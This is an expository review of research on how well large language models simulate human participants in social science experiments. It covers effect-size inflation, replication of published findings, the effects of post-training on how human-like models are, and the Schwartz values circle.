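*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) reports the best-known test of this kind. It covers 70 survey experiments, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants from nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond to the material in each condition, and the treatment effects calculated from its simulated answers correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which included 476 effects, reports a correlation of 0.85.

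The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results can't be the main explanation for it. The correlation was lower in a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments at once).

GPT-4 had therefore learned something general about what influences Americans' answers, but that knowledge could still be a folk theory. It was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and on the megastudies it was comparable to pooled experts. Similarly, in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4's forecasts for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions correlated with the results at 0.89, and those of 119 experts at 0.87. If people can forecast experiments this well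 from what they believe about other people, a model that had learned only those beliefs could do so too.

### The right order and the wrong size

Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who commented on the study, puts the overestimate at around a factor of two.

A correlation can't reveal this error, because multiplying every forecast by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose three messages have real effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and a model forecasts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The correlation is 1, but each forecast is off by the size of the real effect, so forecasting zero for every message would have been just as accurate.

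This can be made more general. Let s be the number by which one should divide the forecasts to make them as accurate as possible, and let R² be the share of the squared error of a zero forecast that the corrected forecasts remove. The share that the uncorrected forecasts remove is then

R² × (1 − (s − 1)²).

When s = 1, the forecasts need no correction for size, and when s = 2, they are no better than predicting zero for every effect. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much of the squared error GPT-4's forecasts removed, before and after a correction for size. They used the 156 comparisons in the archive for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. The forecasts correlated at 0.81 with the results, but removed only 10 per cent of the squared error before the correction, compared with 66 per cent after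 it. These figures imply an s of about 1.9, which is consistent with Bickley's description.

Shao and colleagues also counted how often a forecast was demonstrably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human result. GPT-4's forecasts met this standard in 58 of the 156 comparisons, while a forecast of zero met it in 72. Correcting the size of GPT-4's forecasts raised its count to 76. Small effects don't fully explain GPT-4's successes, because it succeeded in 16 comparisons where zero failed, and a simulation that ignored the treatments would have done so in only one or two.

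The usual explanations for over-tidy simulations don't fit this exaggeration very well. With a correlation of 0.81, well-calibrated forecasts from limited information should typically be about 0.8 times as large as the measured effects, but GPT-4's were about 1.6 times as large. Random error in people's answers doesn't explain this, because it averages out within each group and so doesn't change the difference between the averages. Shao and colleagues expressed both the real and the simulated effects in human standard deviations, so a narrow spread in GPT-4's answers can't have inflated the figures. Inattention is a better candidate, because participants who skip a message can't respond to it, but close to half of them would have had to skip it to account for the exaggeration.

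A belief that messages change minds more easily than they do would produce the same error, and most people may well hold that belief. One way to check is to test whether human forecasts of the same experiments are too large by a similar factor.

### Newer models and direct forecasts

Newer models don't necessarily exaggerate effect sizes. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the research plans for recent economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked directly for the treatment effects. The results became public only after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, and its squared error was 47 per cent lower than that of always forecasting zero. For the three newest models, the slope of the line relating forecasts to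 results was between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would mean that the forecast and actual effects matched in size.

That is far better than GPT-4's performance, but the models were newer, the subject was economic interventions, and no model was asked to play a survey respondent. Vivalt also told the models to take account of uncertainty, which would encourage more cautious forecasts. The oldest model in the comparison, GPT-5.1, still removed 25 per cent of the squared error on the same questions, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the latest models. Asking directly for forecasts may have helped, as it did when Jang and colleagues asked directly for the distribution of opinions.

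A new model can also underestimate an experiment's effect when it simulates the participants. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate the participants in two experiments that told people how many others share their concern about the climate. Real participants revised their beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations on average, and the simulated ones by only 0.065. Each simulated participant's prompt included a real person's earlier answers, and Sonnet's responses may have stayed too close to them.

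Sonnet matched people on three of four tests of whether participants intended to act or speak up. But the real effects on intentions were so small that a forecast of no effect would have matched on all four.

### Replicating 156 published experiments

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used a larger and more varied set of 156 experiments from leading journals. They had GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 act as participants, who read about an invented situation, such as a conflict at work, and say how they would respond.

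The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects (the overall effects of a treatment) but 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect depends on another factor. For example, criticism from a manager might discourage new employees but not experienced ones. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports a wider gap for media research, with 76 per cent of main effects and 27 per cent of interactions reproduced.

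Human replications succeed less often for interactions than for main effects, so a similar gap in a model's predictions is only weak evidence that it learned simple theories, such as that criticism discourages people. Because interactions need larger samples to detect, more of the published ones are probably wrong, and failing to reproduce those isn't a flaw in a model.

The models' effects were two to three times as large as the human ones. In 68 to 83 per cent of the cases where the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one. This looks like good evidence that the models learned idealized theories of psychology, because researchers test hypotheses that sound plausible, and a model that had learned what sounds plausible would confirm them whether or not people behave that way.

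But a narrow spread of answers could produce the same result. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ by 0.10 standard deviations. The test statistic is 0.10/√(2/100), or about 0.7, well below the 1.97 needed for significance. If a model reproduces the same difference between the averages, but the standard deviation of its answers within each group is a third as large, the statistic triples to 2.1 and the effect becomes significant. The effect size in standard deviations also triples.

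Li gives roughly this explanation in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. People's minds wander, while a model stays the same from call to call, so differences within groups are smaller and differences between groups are larger. Removing noise would explain the smaller differences within groups, but not the larger differences between them. Random error would also have to be very large to explain the whole excess, because removing it doubles an effect only if the human measure has a reliability of just 0.25. Comparing the raw differences between group averages would be more informative, especially in the studies that found no effect in people.

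Inflation depends heavily on the model. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) had three models rate the accuracy of political headlines in place of 522 participants, some of whom had seen an AI-generated credibility label next to each headline. The label accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variance in people's ratings and 0.2 per cent in GPT-5.2's. It accounted for 16.8 per cent in the ratings of a very small Llama model, an effect roughly eight times as large as the one in people when measured in standard deviations. If inflated effects came from a belief common in text, one would expect the models to differ less, though a small model may also handle the task badly for other reasons.

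Post-training probably affects the results on some subjects. Cui and colleagues found that the models reproduced significantly fewer findings on race, gender and ethics. According to Tsinghua University's account, the models tended to give ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms.

### Findings that failed with people

Many Labs 2 was a large project that repeated 28 published studies, most of them with more participants than the original. One that replicated was an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman on discounts. The 7,228 new participants were more willing to travel 20 minutes to save $20 when the item cost $30 than when it cost $250.

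In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) selected the 14 studies that used only text. Nine had replicated with people and five had not. They generated 1,000 responses from each of four models for each experimental setup, and counted a finding as reproduced if the effect was significant and in the original direction.

They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1, as implied by the reported accuracy figures. The totals differ because the researchers dropped studies in which a model gave too many unusable answers.

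| Model | Reproduced, of findings that replicated with people | Reproduced, of findings that failed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | half | none |
| Qwen 2 7B | 3 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 |

The three small models mostly did not reproduce the findings that had failed to replicate. If they had copied the original papers, or textbooks based on them, they should have reproduced these findings as often as the ones that had replicated. GPT-4o did the opposite at this temperature, but at 0.5 it reproduced four of the seven findings that had replicated and only one of the three that had not.

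This is weak evidence against simple copying. If Mistral's six successes had fallen at random among its 11 studies, the result would have been at least this good about a fifth of the time. The models were also tested on the same few studies, so their agreement adds less evidence than four independent tests would. Some of their apparent accuracy may also reflect an inability to find any effect. When a model gave the same answer every time, the researchers could not calculate an effect and counted the finding as not reproduced, which is the correct verdict for a failed study whatever the reason. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, had already found such uniform answers when they gave GPT-3.5 studies from the same project.

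When the answers were very similar but not identical, the effects became implausibly large. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects exceeded 4 standard deviations, and one reached 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies it replicated exceeded 2.

Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, years before developers trained these models, so the training text could have included reports that a finding had failed to replicate. Findings that failed to replicate only after a model's training would make a cleaner test.

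### Telling a model which experiment it is in

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested more directly whether models imitate published results. It ran several classic experiments, mostly on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and varied whether the prompt named the experiment or presented the same task as routine. It also included versions with invented content that the model was unlikely to have seen.

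In Asch's conformity experiment, participants judge which of several lines matches another after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. People go along with the group about a third of the time. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment, but conformed 83 per cent of the time when it did, often after stating the right answer. With invented symbols in place of the lines, it conformed 39 per cent of the time. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case.

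Framing effects, such as the one in Kahneman and Tversky's gambles, showed a similar pattern. The share of people who choose a guaranteed outcome over a gamble differs by about 50 percentage points depending on whether the same choice is described in terms of gains or losses. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was 2 points when the prompt did not name the effect and 62 when it did. In a new scenario, naming the effect produced a difference of 79 points. Memory of the published figure can't explain why the effect was larger in the new scenario. The model seems to have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and to have exaggerated it.

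That is close to what learning a textbook theory would look like, though the name may also have hinted at what to do. Bose suggests testing this by giving the model the wrong name. The model also doesn't reproduce every textbook effect. People often continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, but gpt-oss-120B showed practically no such tendency, even when the prompt named the effect. The material stated that continuing had poor prospects, so the sensible answer was easy to work out, as it was in many of the gambles discussed earlier.

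Naming is an extreme case, but models can also recognize an experiment from its materials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized one of the two climate experiments in all 20 of Shao and colleagues' attempts, but did not recall the published percentage central to it.

### Changing the meaning with a word

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models match people only on familiar material. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's moral judgements of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder and colleagues slightly reworded 30 of these scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

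| What the person did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and looked for its *owner* / *key* | 3.36 / −0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
| Set traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

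All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75.

Llama 3.1 70B's ratings moved by 1.18 points, and those of Centaur, a version of it further trained on answers from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. The results for these two models are less clear-cut. Schröder and colleagues also measured how closely ratings of the reworded scenarios followed ratings of the originals. Neither model differed significantly from people on this measure after correction for multiple tests, but both did in a second test, which compared regression lines.

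People disagreed more about the reworded scenarios, some of which are odd (one involves helping an elderly neighbour paint his dog). But each version had nearly 190 raters, so the human averages are precise to within a few tenths of a point, and noise can't explain the gap.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize from similar wording rather than similar meaning. If so, the 0.95 correlation was weak evidence that GPT-3.5 had learned how people make moral judgements. But the failure doesn't suggest that the models learned an idealized theory of people either. Shaving an old man differs from humiliating him under any folk theory of morality, so a model that applied one should have changed its ratings about as much as people did. GPT-4o-mini apparently responded to the familiar scenario and didn't account for the changed word. All four models were either released by the end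 of 2024 or built on one that was, and newer models may handle such changes better.

Even GPT-4o-mini's predictions sometimes change when a message's meaning does. Li and Ji rewrote three of the climate messages to argue the opposite. For a message about scientific agreement, this lowered the predicted effect on belief by 4.5 points out of 100, although milder edits sometimes lowered the predictions by similar amounts. The predicted effects on what people would do about the climate did not change consistently.

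### From belief to action

Li and Ji's simulations also tied beliefs to actions too closely. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated at 0.11 with how much they did in a task that measured action. The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation, and it rose to 0.75 when the researchers had the model reason through Value-Belief-Norm theory, in which people's values and beliefs lead them to feel obliged to act.

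Random error could reduce a correlation from 0.39 to 0.11 only if both measures had reliabilities of about 0.28. Predicting from few facts is a more likely cause. Correlating the regressions' predictions of belief with their predictions of action would show how much of the excess it explains.

Any remainder might come from the folk idea that people act on what they believe. The academic literature is a less likely source, because it has a name for the discrepancy (the intention–behaviour gap). Reminding the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes did not reliably reduce the error in its predictions of the effect on action. The error fell by 2 points for one message, barely changed for another, and rose by 8 points for a third.

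Prompting the models to reason through the textbook theory made simulated people follow it most closely and made the link between belief and action least realistic, but it also gave the most accurate treatment effects of any prompt. The average error fell from about 9 points to between 5.4 and 5.8 across the three models, still above the regressions' 4.3 or 4.4.

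## Base models compared with trained assistants

Most of the models in the studies so far were assistants, so their tidiness could have come from either pretraining text or post-training. Some developers release both a base model and the assistant they made from it, so the two can be compared directly.

### Scoring a model on every human response

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind. It tested models on Psych-201, a collection of records from hundreds of psychology experiments. The collection contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, in tasks that range from gambling to recognizing words.

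Each record is a written transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and pressed one key for English words and another for non-words. A model reads the transcript up to a response and assigns a probability to what comes next. Its score for that response is

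score = −ln(probability the model gave to the person's actual response).

Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.80 gives a score of 0.22, and a probability of 0.10 gives 2.30.

Suppose someone accepts the same gamble in 7 out of 10 rounds. The table shows how three invented models would score if each gave the same probability in every round.

| Probability of accepting | Score when the person accepts | Score when the person refuses | Average score |
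|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 |

The most confident model correctly predicts what the person usually does but scores worse than a coin toss. To score well, a model has to predict how much people's responses vary as well as which response is most common.

### A small gap that has grown

Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. Its average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 over those trained to reason and 0.07 over those trained to process images. The post-trained models did even worse when the researchers used the models' usual chat format.

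These differences are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the assistant is worse than a random score from the base model about 53 per cent of the time. However, much of the spread in scores probably comes from responses that are hard for any model to predict, so even a very consistent difference would look small on this measure.

Overconfidence would explain part of the gap, but overconfidence alone would not change how often an assistant picks the most common response. The last two models in the table pick it as often as their base models do. Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models also picked people's actual responses less often, so post-training must have changed which responses they favour.

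The gap was widest in experiments on reasoning and on how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's mental shortcuts and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible, but the assistants' lower accuracy doesn't show that they erred toward greater rationality.

The gap has also grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. Meanwhile, the base models got better at predicting people. This may help explain why earlier research reached the opposite conclusion. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models behave more like people. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan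 and Christiansen) argued the same for language tasks, based on tests of three versions of GPT-3. Older base models may have understood the tasks so poorly that the benefit of learning to follow instructions outweighed any harm from the training.

Personas made almost no difference to the predictions. Binz and colleagues put facts about the participant before the transcript, including age, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores when available. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and it was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' success with long interviews, because the transcripts already contained the participant's earlier responses in the same task, which probably predict the next response better than the person's age does.

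### Games with and without a history

The Psych-201 results don't show whether post-training moves predictions towards a theory of how people behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examined this question using 120 pairs of base and post-trained models and 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games. In one game, people accepted or rejected offers for dividing a sum of money. The researchers correlated the probability that a model assigned to each decision with what the person did.

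They excluded pairs in which either model rarely gave a usable answer or neither predicted people even moderately well. The base model did better in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons, but the result depended on whether the players had a history with each other. The table shows how many comparisons each kind of model won.

| Decisions | Base model better | Assistant better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
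| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiating a price, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between gambles | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training biases models towards how people ought to act. This bias improves predictions of people's choices in games played once, where those choices correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.62. It makes predictions worse in repeated games, where people retaliate, return favours and remember who misled them.

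Post-training moved the models towards the textbook theory in the one-shot games, where the assistants' predictions correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than the base models' (0.41 against 0.28). The correlation for people was 0.62, so neither kind of model was more rational than people by this measure. Erratic predictions could have lowered the correlations for both kinds of model. The assistants also had to answer immediately, unlike GPT-4o when it reasoned its way to expected value in the study of gambles.

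The base models may also succeed in later rounds simply because they are trained only to continue patterns in text, and someone who has rejected three low offers will probably reject a fourth. Shapira and colleagues leave open what causes the base models' advantage. The advantage doesn't seem to come from assistants answering for themselves, because the base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons when the models were prompted to predict what a human would do.

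### Where people agree and where they differ

A benchmark that combines 20 data sets seems at first to favour assistants. For Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, 45 models predicted what share of a group would give each answer to questions about opinions, moral dilemmas, gambles and more. The score compares a model's error with that of an even split between the answers:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people).

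If 80 per cent of people choose the first of two answers and the model predicts 70 per cent, the model's distance is 0.10 and the even split's is 0.30, so the model scores 67. To avoid dividing by zero, the benchmark uses the even split's average distance across a whole data set. The best model at publication, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9.

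However, the two kinds of model did different tasks. The assistants stated percentages, while Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities these models gave to each answer. When the researchers read the assistants' predictions the same way, the assistants' scores fell sharply, many to far below zero. The assistants' advantage therefore fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that post-training generally helps models describe a population.

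Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more divided, with a correlation of −0.94 between disagreement and benefit across groups of questions. It disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-answer question, and base models did better on questions more divided than that.

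Some of that advantage may come from predicting a near-even split on every question. A model could do that without having learned anything about people's answers, and it would be nearly right whenever people were evenly divided. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.2 overall, hardly better than an even split, so it may have done well on divisive questions without having learned which ones were divisive.

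Hu and colleagues also estimated that narrower predictions lowered the instruction-tuned models' scores by about 1.7 points, while other effects of the tuning, probably including a better grasp of the instructions, raised them by about 6.5.

Even the best assistants often did worse than an even split on questions about Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy theories. Hu and colleagues suggest that training to be harmless makes it harder for models to represent such views. But the assistants did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which is harder to explain by that training.

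### Why rewarding good answers narrows the range

Suppose a model plays people who have received an unfair offer. It refuses politely 50 per cent of the time, accepts grudgingly 30 per cent of the time and replies with an insult 20 per cent of the time. Raters give these replies 1, 0.5 and 0 points. The model's average reward is 0.65, but a model that always refused politely would average 1. Training that only maximizes average reward therefore pushes the model towards giving that reply every time, even if raters liked it only slightly more than the others.

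Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. As *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the penalty opposes the narrowing without removing its cause. The best compromise between reward and penalty is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

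| Reply | Reward | Before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1 | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Grudging acceptance | 0.5 | 30% | 17% | 5% |
| Insult | 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.3% |

The trained model has only learned which replies raters prefer, which makes it look as if it had learned a theory that people are polite. Its behaviour therefore narrows towards what people approve of.

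Supervised fine-tuning also reduces the variety of a model's answers, in some models more than rewards do. In this stage, which usually comes first in post-training, the model learns to copy example answers and receives no reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning at each stage of training for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. A version that copied the answers of two other AI models lost 62 per cent of its variety during supervised fine-tuning. A version with examples from more sources lost 38 per cent during that stage, and another 23 points when it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

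By contrast, versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of their variety on average. But the training for most of them rewarded things like correct mathematics and working code, so they are not a good test of how human approval affects variety.

Which training stage narrows a model more also differs between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning did more of the narrowing in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, while training on preferences did more in the 13-billion-parameter version. Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model because developers choose examples of good answers, often written by other assistants. It shouldn't do so if the examples are as varied as people's own answers.

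### Centaur and what text did not supply

Post-training can also make a model more like people. Binz and other researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201 with data from 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the experiments, according to *Centaur*, a critical commentary named after the model.

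A model could succeed on those experiments by learning their particular patterns, so new experiments are a better test. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's predictions of people improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 tasks it had not been trained on. This gain is more than twice the typical loss from instruction tuning.

Training Llama on human data from 160 experiments, which produced Centaur, improved its predictions of how people behave in other experiments. Centaur must therefore have gained something from the human data that Llama had not learned from text or was not using. It could have learned measured regularities, such as how quickly people abandon an option that has stopped giving rewards, or something less interesting, such as how random people's responses generally are. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by adjusting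 the confidence of Llama's predictions with a single number, fitted to human data, and checking how much of Centaur's advantage remains.

On SimBench, which covers many topics outside the psychology laboratory, Centaur scored 8.5 and the Llama base model scored 1.2. The Llama assistant scored 16.6, but it had the easier task of stating percentages.

Centaur's developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind, but critics dispute this. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't. There is also evidence that Centaur's outputs don't always match people's. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers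 and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In Schröder and colleagues' study, Centaur also responded less than people did to the rewording of moral scenarios.

A model can learn measured regularities in human behaviour without sharing the mechanism that produces them, just as a forecaster can learn that a falling barometer precedes rain. The critics are right that good predictions don't amount to a theory of the mind, but Centaur's failures on memory and reaction times are more relevant here because they suggest that what it learned doesn't extend to every kind of human behaviour.

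### Idealizations tested in both kinds of model

A base model can predict people better overall than a trained assistant and still have learned an idealized theory of them. Researchers therefore need to look for each idealization separately, and they have done this for only a few.

Fine-tuning can narrow the spread of a model's answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of real participants in the World Values Survey and had them answer six of its questions. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave answers that varied 1.22 times as much as people's. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio fell to 0.59, and it stayed between 0.60 and 0.64 through later stages of training.

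However, the base model did not predict individuals' answers more accurately. It gave the person's exact answer 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 52.6 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. Ziaei had the models give their single most likely answer. Good guesses from a short description should vary less than people's real answers, so the base model's wide spread looks partly like erratic guessing. Its answers still matched the overall human distribution more closely than those of any other model in the study.

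Grief-Albert and colleagues had three pairs of models, each a base model and a trained assistant, play Americans from groups such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes, and answer 59 questions about the economy. The base models understated the differences between groups, at about 70 per cent of their real size, while the assistants exaggerated them to about twice their real size. The base models were also better at reproducing which groups differ most, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the assistants.

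At least in these models, then, exaggerated group differences seem to arise in post-training. Post-training may not have taught the assistants new stereotypes, though, because their answers were far more repetitive than the base models', and repetition alone can exaggerate group differences, as in simulated polls.

The evidence is weaker for correlations between traits. *The Personality Illusion* compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, all answering as themselves. All of the Big Five traits were related to self-regulation, a measure of self-control, in the tuned models, but only conscientiousness and agreeableness were related to it in the base models. This resembles the amplified correlations that Liu and colleagues found across nine questionnaires, though the models in their study were playing real people.

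Self-reports may also be a poor measure of models' traits. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that, among 56 models, those that agreed more with statements describing a trait also tended to agree more with statements describing its opposite. The correlations were between 0.61 and 0.81, while in people they were between −0.69 and −0.82. The models' scores therefore mainly reflected how readily they agreed with any statement.

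Other idealizations remain largely untested in base models, including the invented chains of cause and effect in the Lithuanian employee survey and the inflated effects of persuasive messages. These tests are difficult to run. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models gave a much larger share of invalid survey responses than instruction-tuned ones. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that developers don't release the base versions of their most capable models, so nobody outside the companies can compare them with the trained versions.

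A base model could have learned the same exaggerated theory as the assistant and still produce a realistic amplification slope, because its answers usually contain more random variation, which weakens correlations. Researchers could avoid this problem by repeating Liu and colleagues' study with the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, and using them to calculate an average predicted answer for each person. These averages would contain no random variation from sampling.

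Researchers could compare the slopes of the base model and the assistant with that of an equally accurate regression. If only the assistant's slope were higher than the regression's, post-training would be the likely cause of the exaggeration. If the base model's slope were also higher, the exaggeration would probably come from the pretraining text. In that case, researchers would still need to check whether people share the exaggerated belief.

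## Human values in theory, in surveys and in models

Research on human values offers a detailed textbook theory and survey data from dozens of countries, so a model's output can be compared with both. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed the theory in 1992. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), he identified ten basic values from a 56-item questionnaire completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A later version of the theory divides them into 19 narrower values.

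### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Self-direction, which means thinking and acting independently, is next to stimulation, the wish for novelty and excitement. Conformity, which means not upsetting people or breaking rules, is on the other side. Someone who quits a steady job to travel may satisfy self-direction and stimulation but go against conformity. The theory therefore predicts that people who care a lot about self-direction will tend to care more than others about stimulation and less about conformity.

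Researchers test this with multidimensional scaling, which uses correlations to map values, placing strongly correlated ones close together and negatively correlated ones far apart. As Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, the answers of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups produce an approximate circle with the values in the expected order. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* reports a similar result for about 2,700 people in Switzerland and Britain. Its map had a misfit of only 0.056, where 0 is a perfect fit.

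A neat circle doesn't require strong correlations, because common versions of the method use only the rank order of the correlations. *Value Faces* (2026) examined the values people showed in conversations. Correlations between these values fell steadily with distance around the circle, as the theory predicts, but only from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposite ones. People's questionnaire answers are also less consistent for some values than for others. The three humility items have a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.47. Rozen and colleagues add that earlier studies of newspapers and social media found the values in text but not necessarily the relations between them. Those studies mostly counted words, so they may have missed relations that depend on context.

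### Simulated people with a guiding value

Rozen and colleagues tested whether a model's answers within one conversation fit together the way one person's values do. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, answered a 57-item questionnaire about the 19 values. Each item describes someone, such as a man who thinks it is important to form his own views, and the respondent rates how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6.

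Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire and its instructions. Three others had the model answer as someone with a given name, as someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby, or as a character it had invented. The last, called a value anchor, described a person by one guiding value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

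The table shows how far the map of each model's answers was from the human map, with 0 for a perfect match. These results are for the least random setting.

| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic facts | Invented character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
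| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

With the basic prompt, the answers either hardly varied between runs or were inconsistent within a run. Value anchors worked best because they changed the ratings of other values too. The anchored value got the highest rating, its neighbours on the circle of values were rated nearly as high, and the values opposite it were rated lowest. On average, the ratings followed a smooth wave around the circle.

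This design almost guarantees a circle if the model knows which values are compatible. Suppose that each simulated person's ratings follow a perfect cosine wave with its peak at the anchor, and that the anchors are evenly spread around the circle. Then

correlation between two values = cosine of the angle between them.

Neighbouring values would correlate at 0.95 and values on opposite sides at about −0.99. Real answers contain other variation, so the models' correlations must have been weaker. Rozen and colleagues compared the values' positions on the maps but did not report an amplification slope, so their results don't show whether the models exaggerated the correlations.

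The anchors also came from Schwartz's theory. A real population doesn't consist of equal numbers of people devoted to each of his values. The circle was usually less accurate when the simulated people differed in other ways, but at a more random setting, Gemma 2 27B matched the human map slightly better with demographic facts (0.15) than with anchors (0.17).

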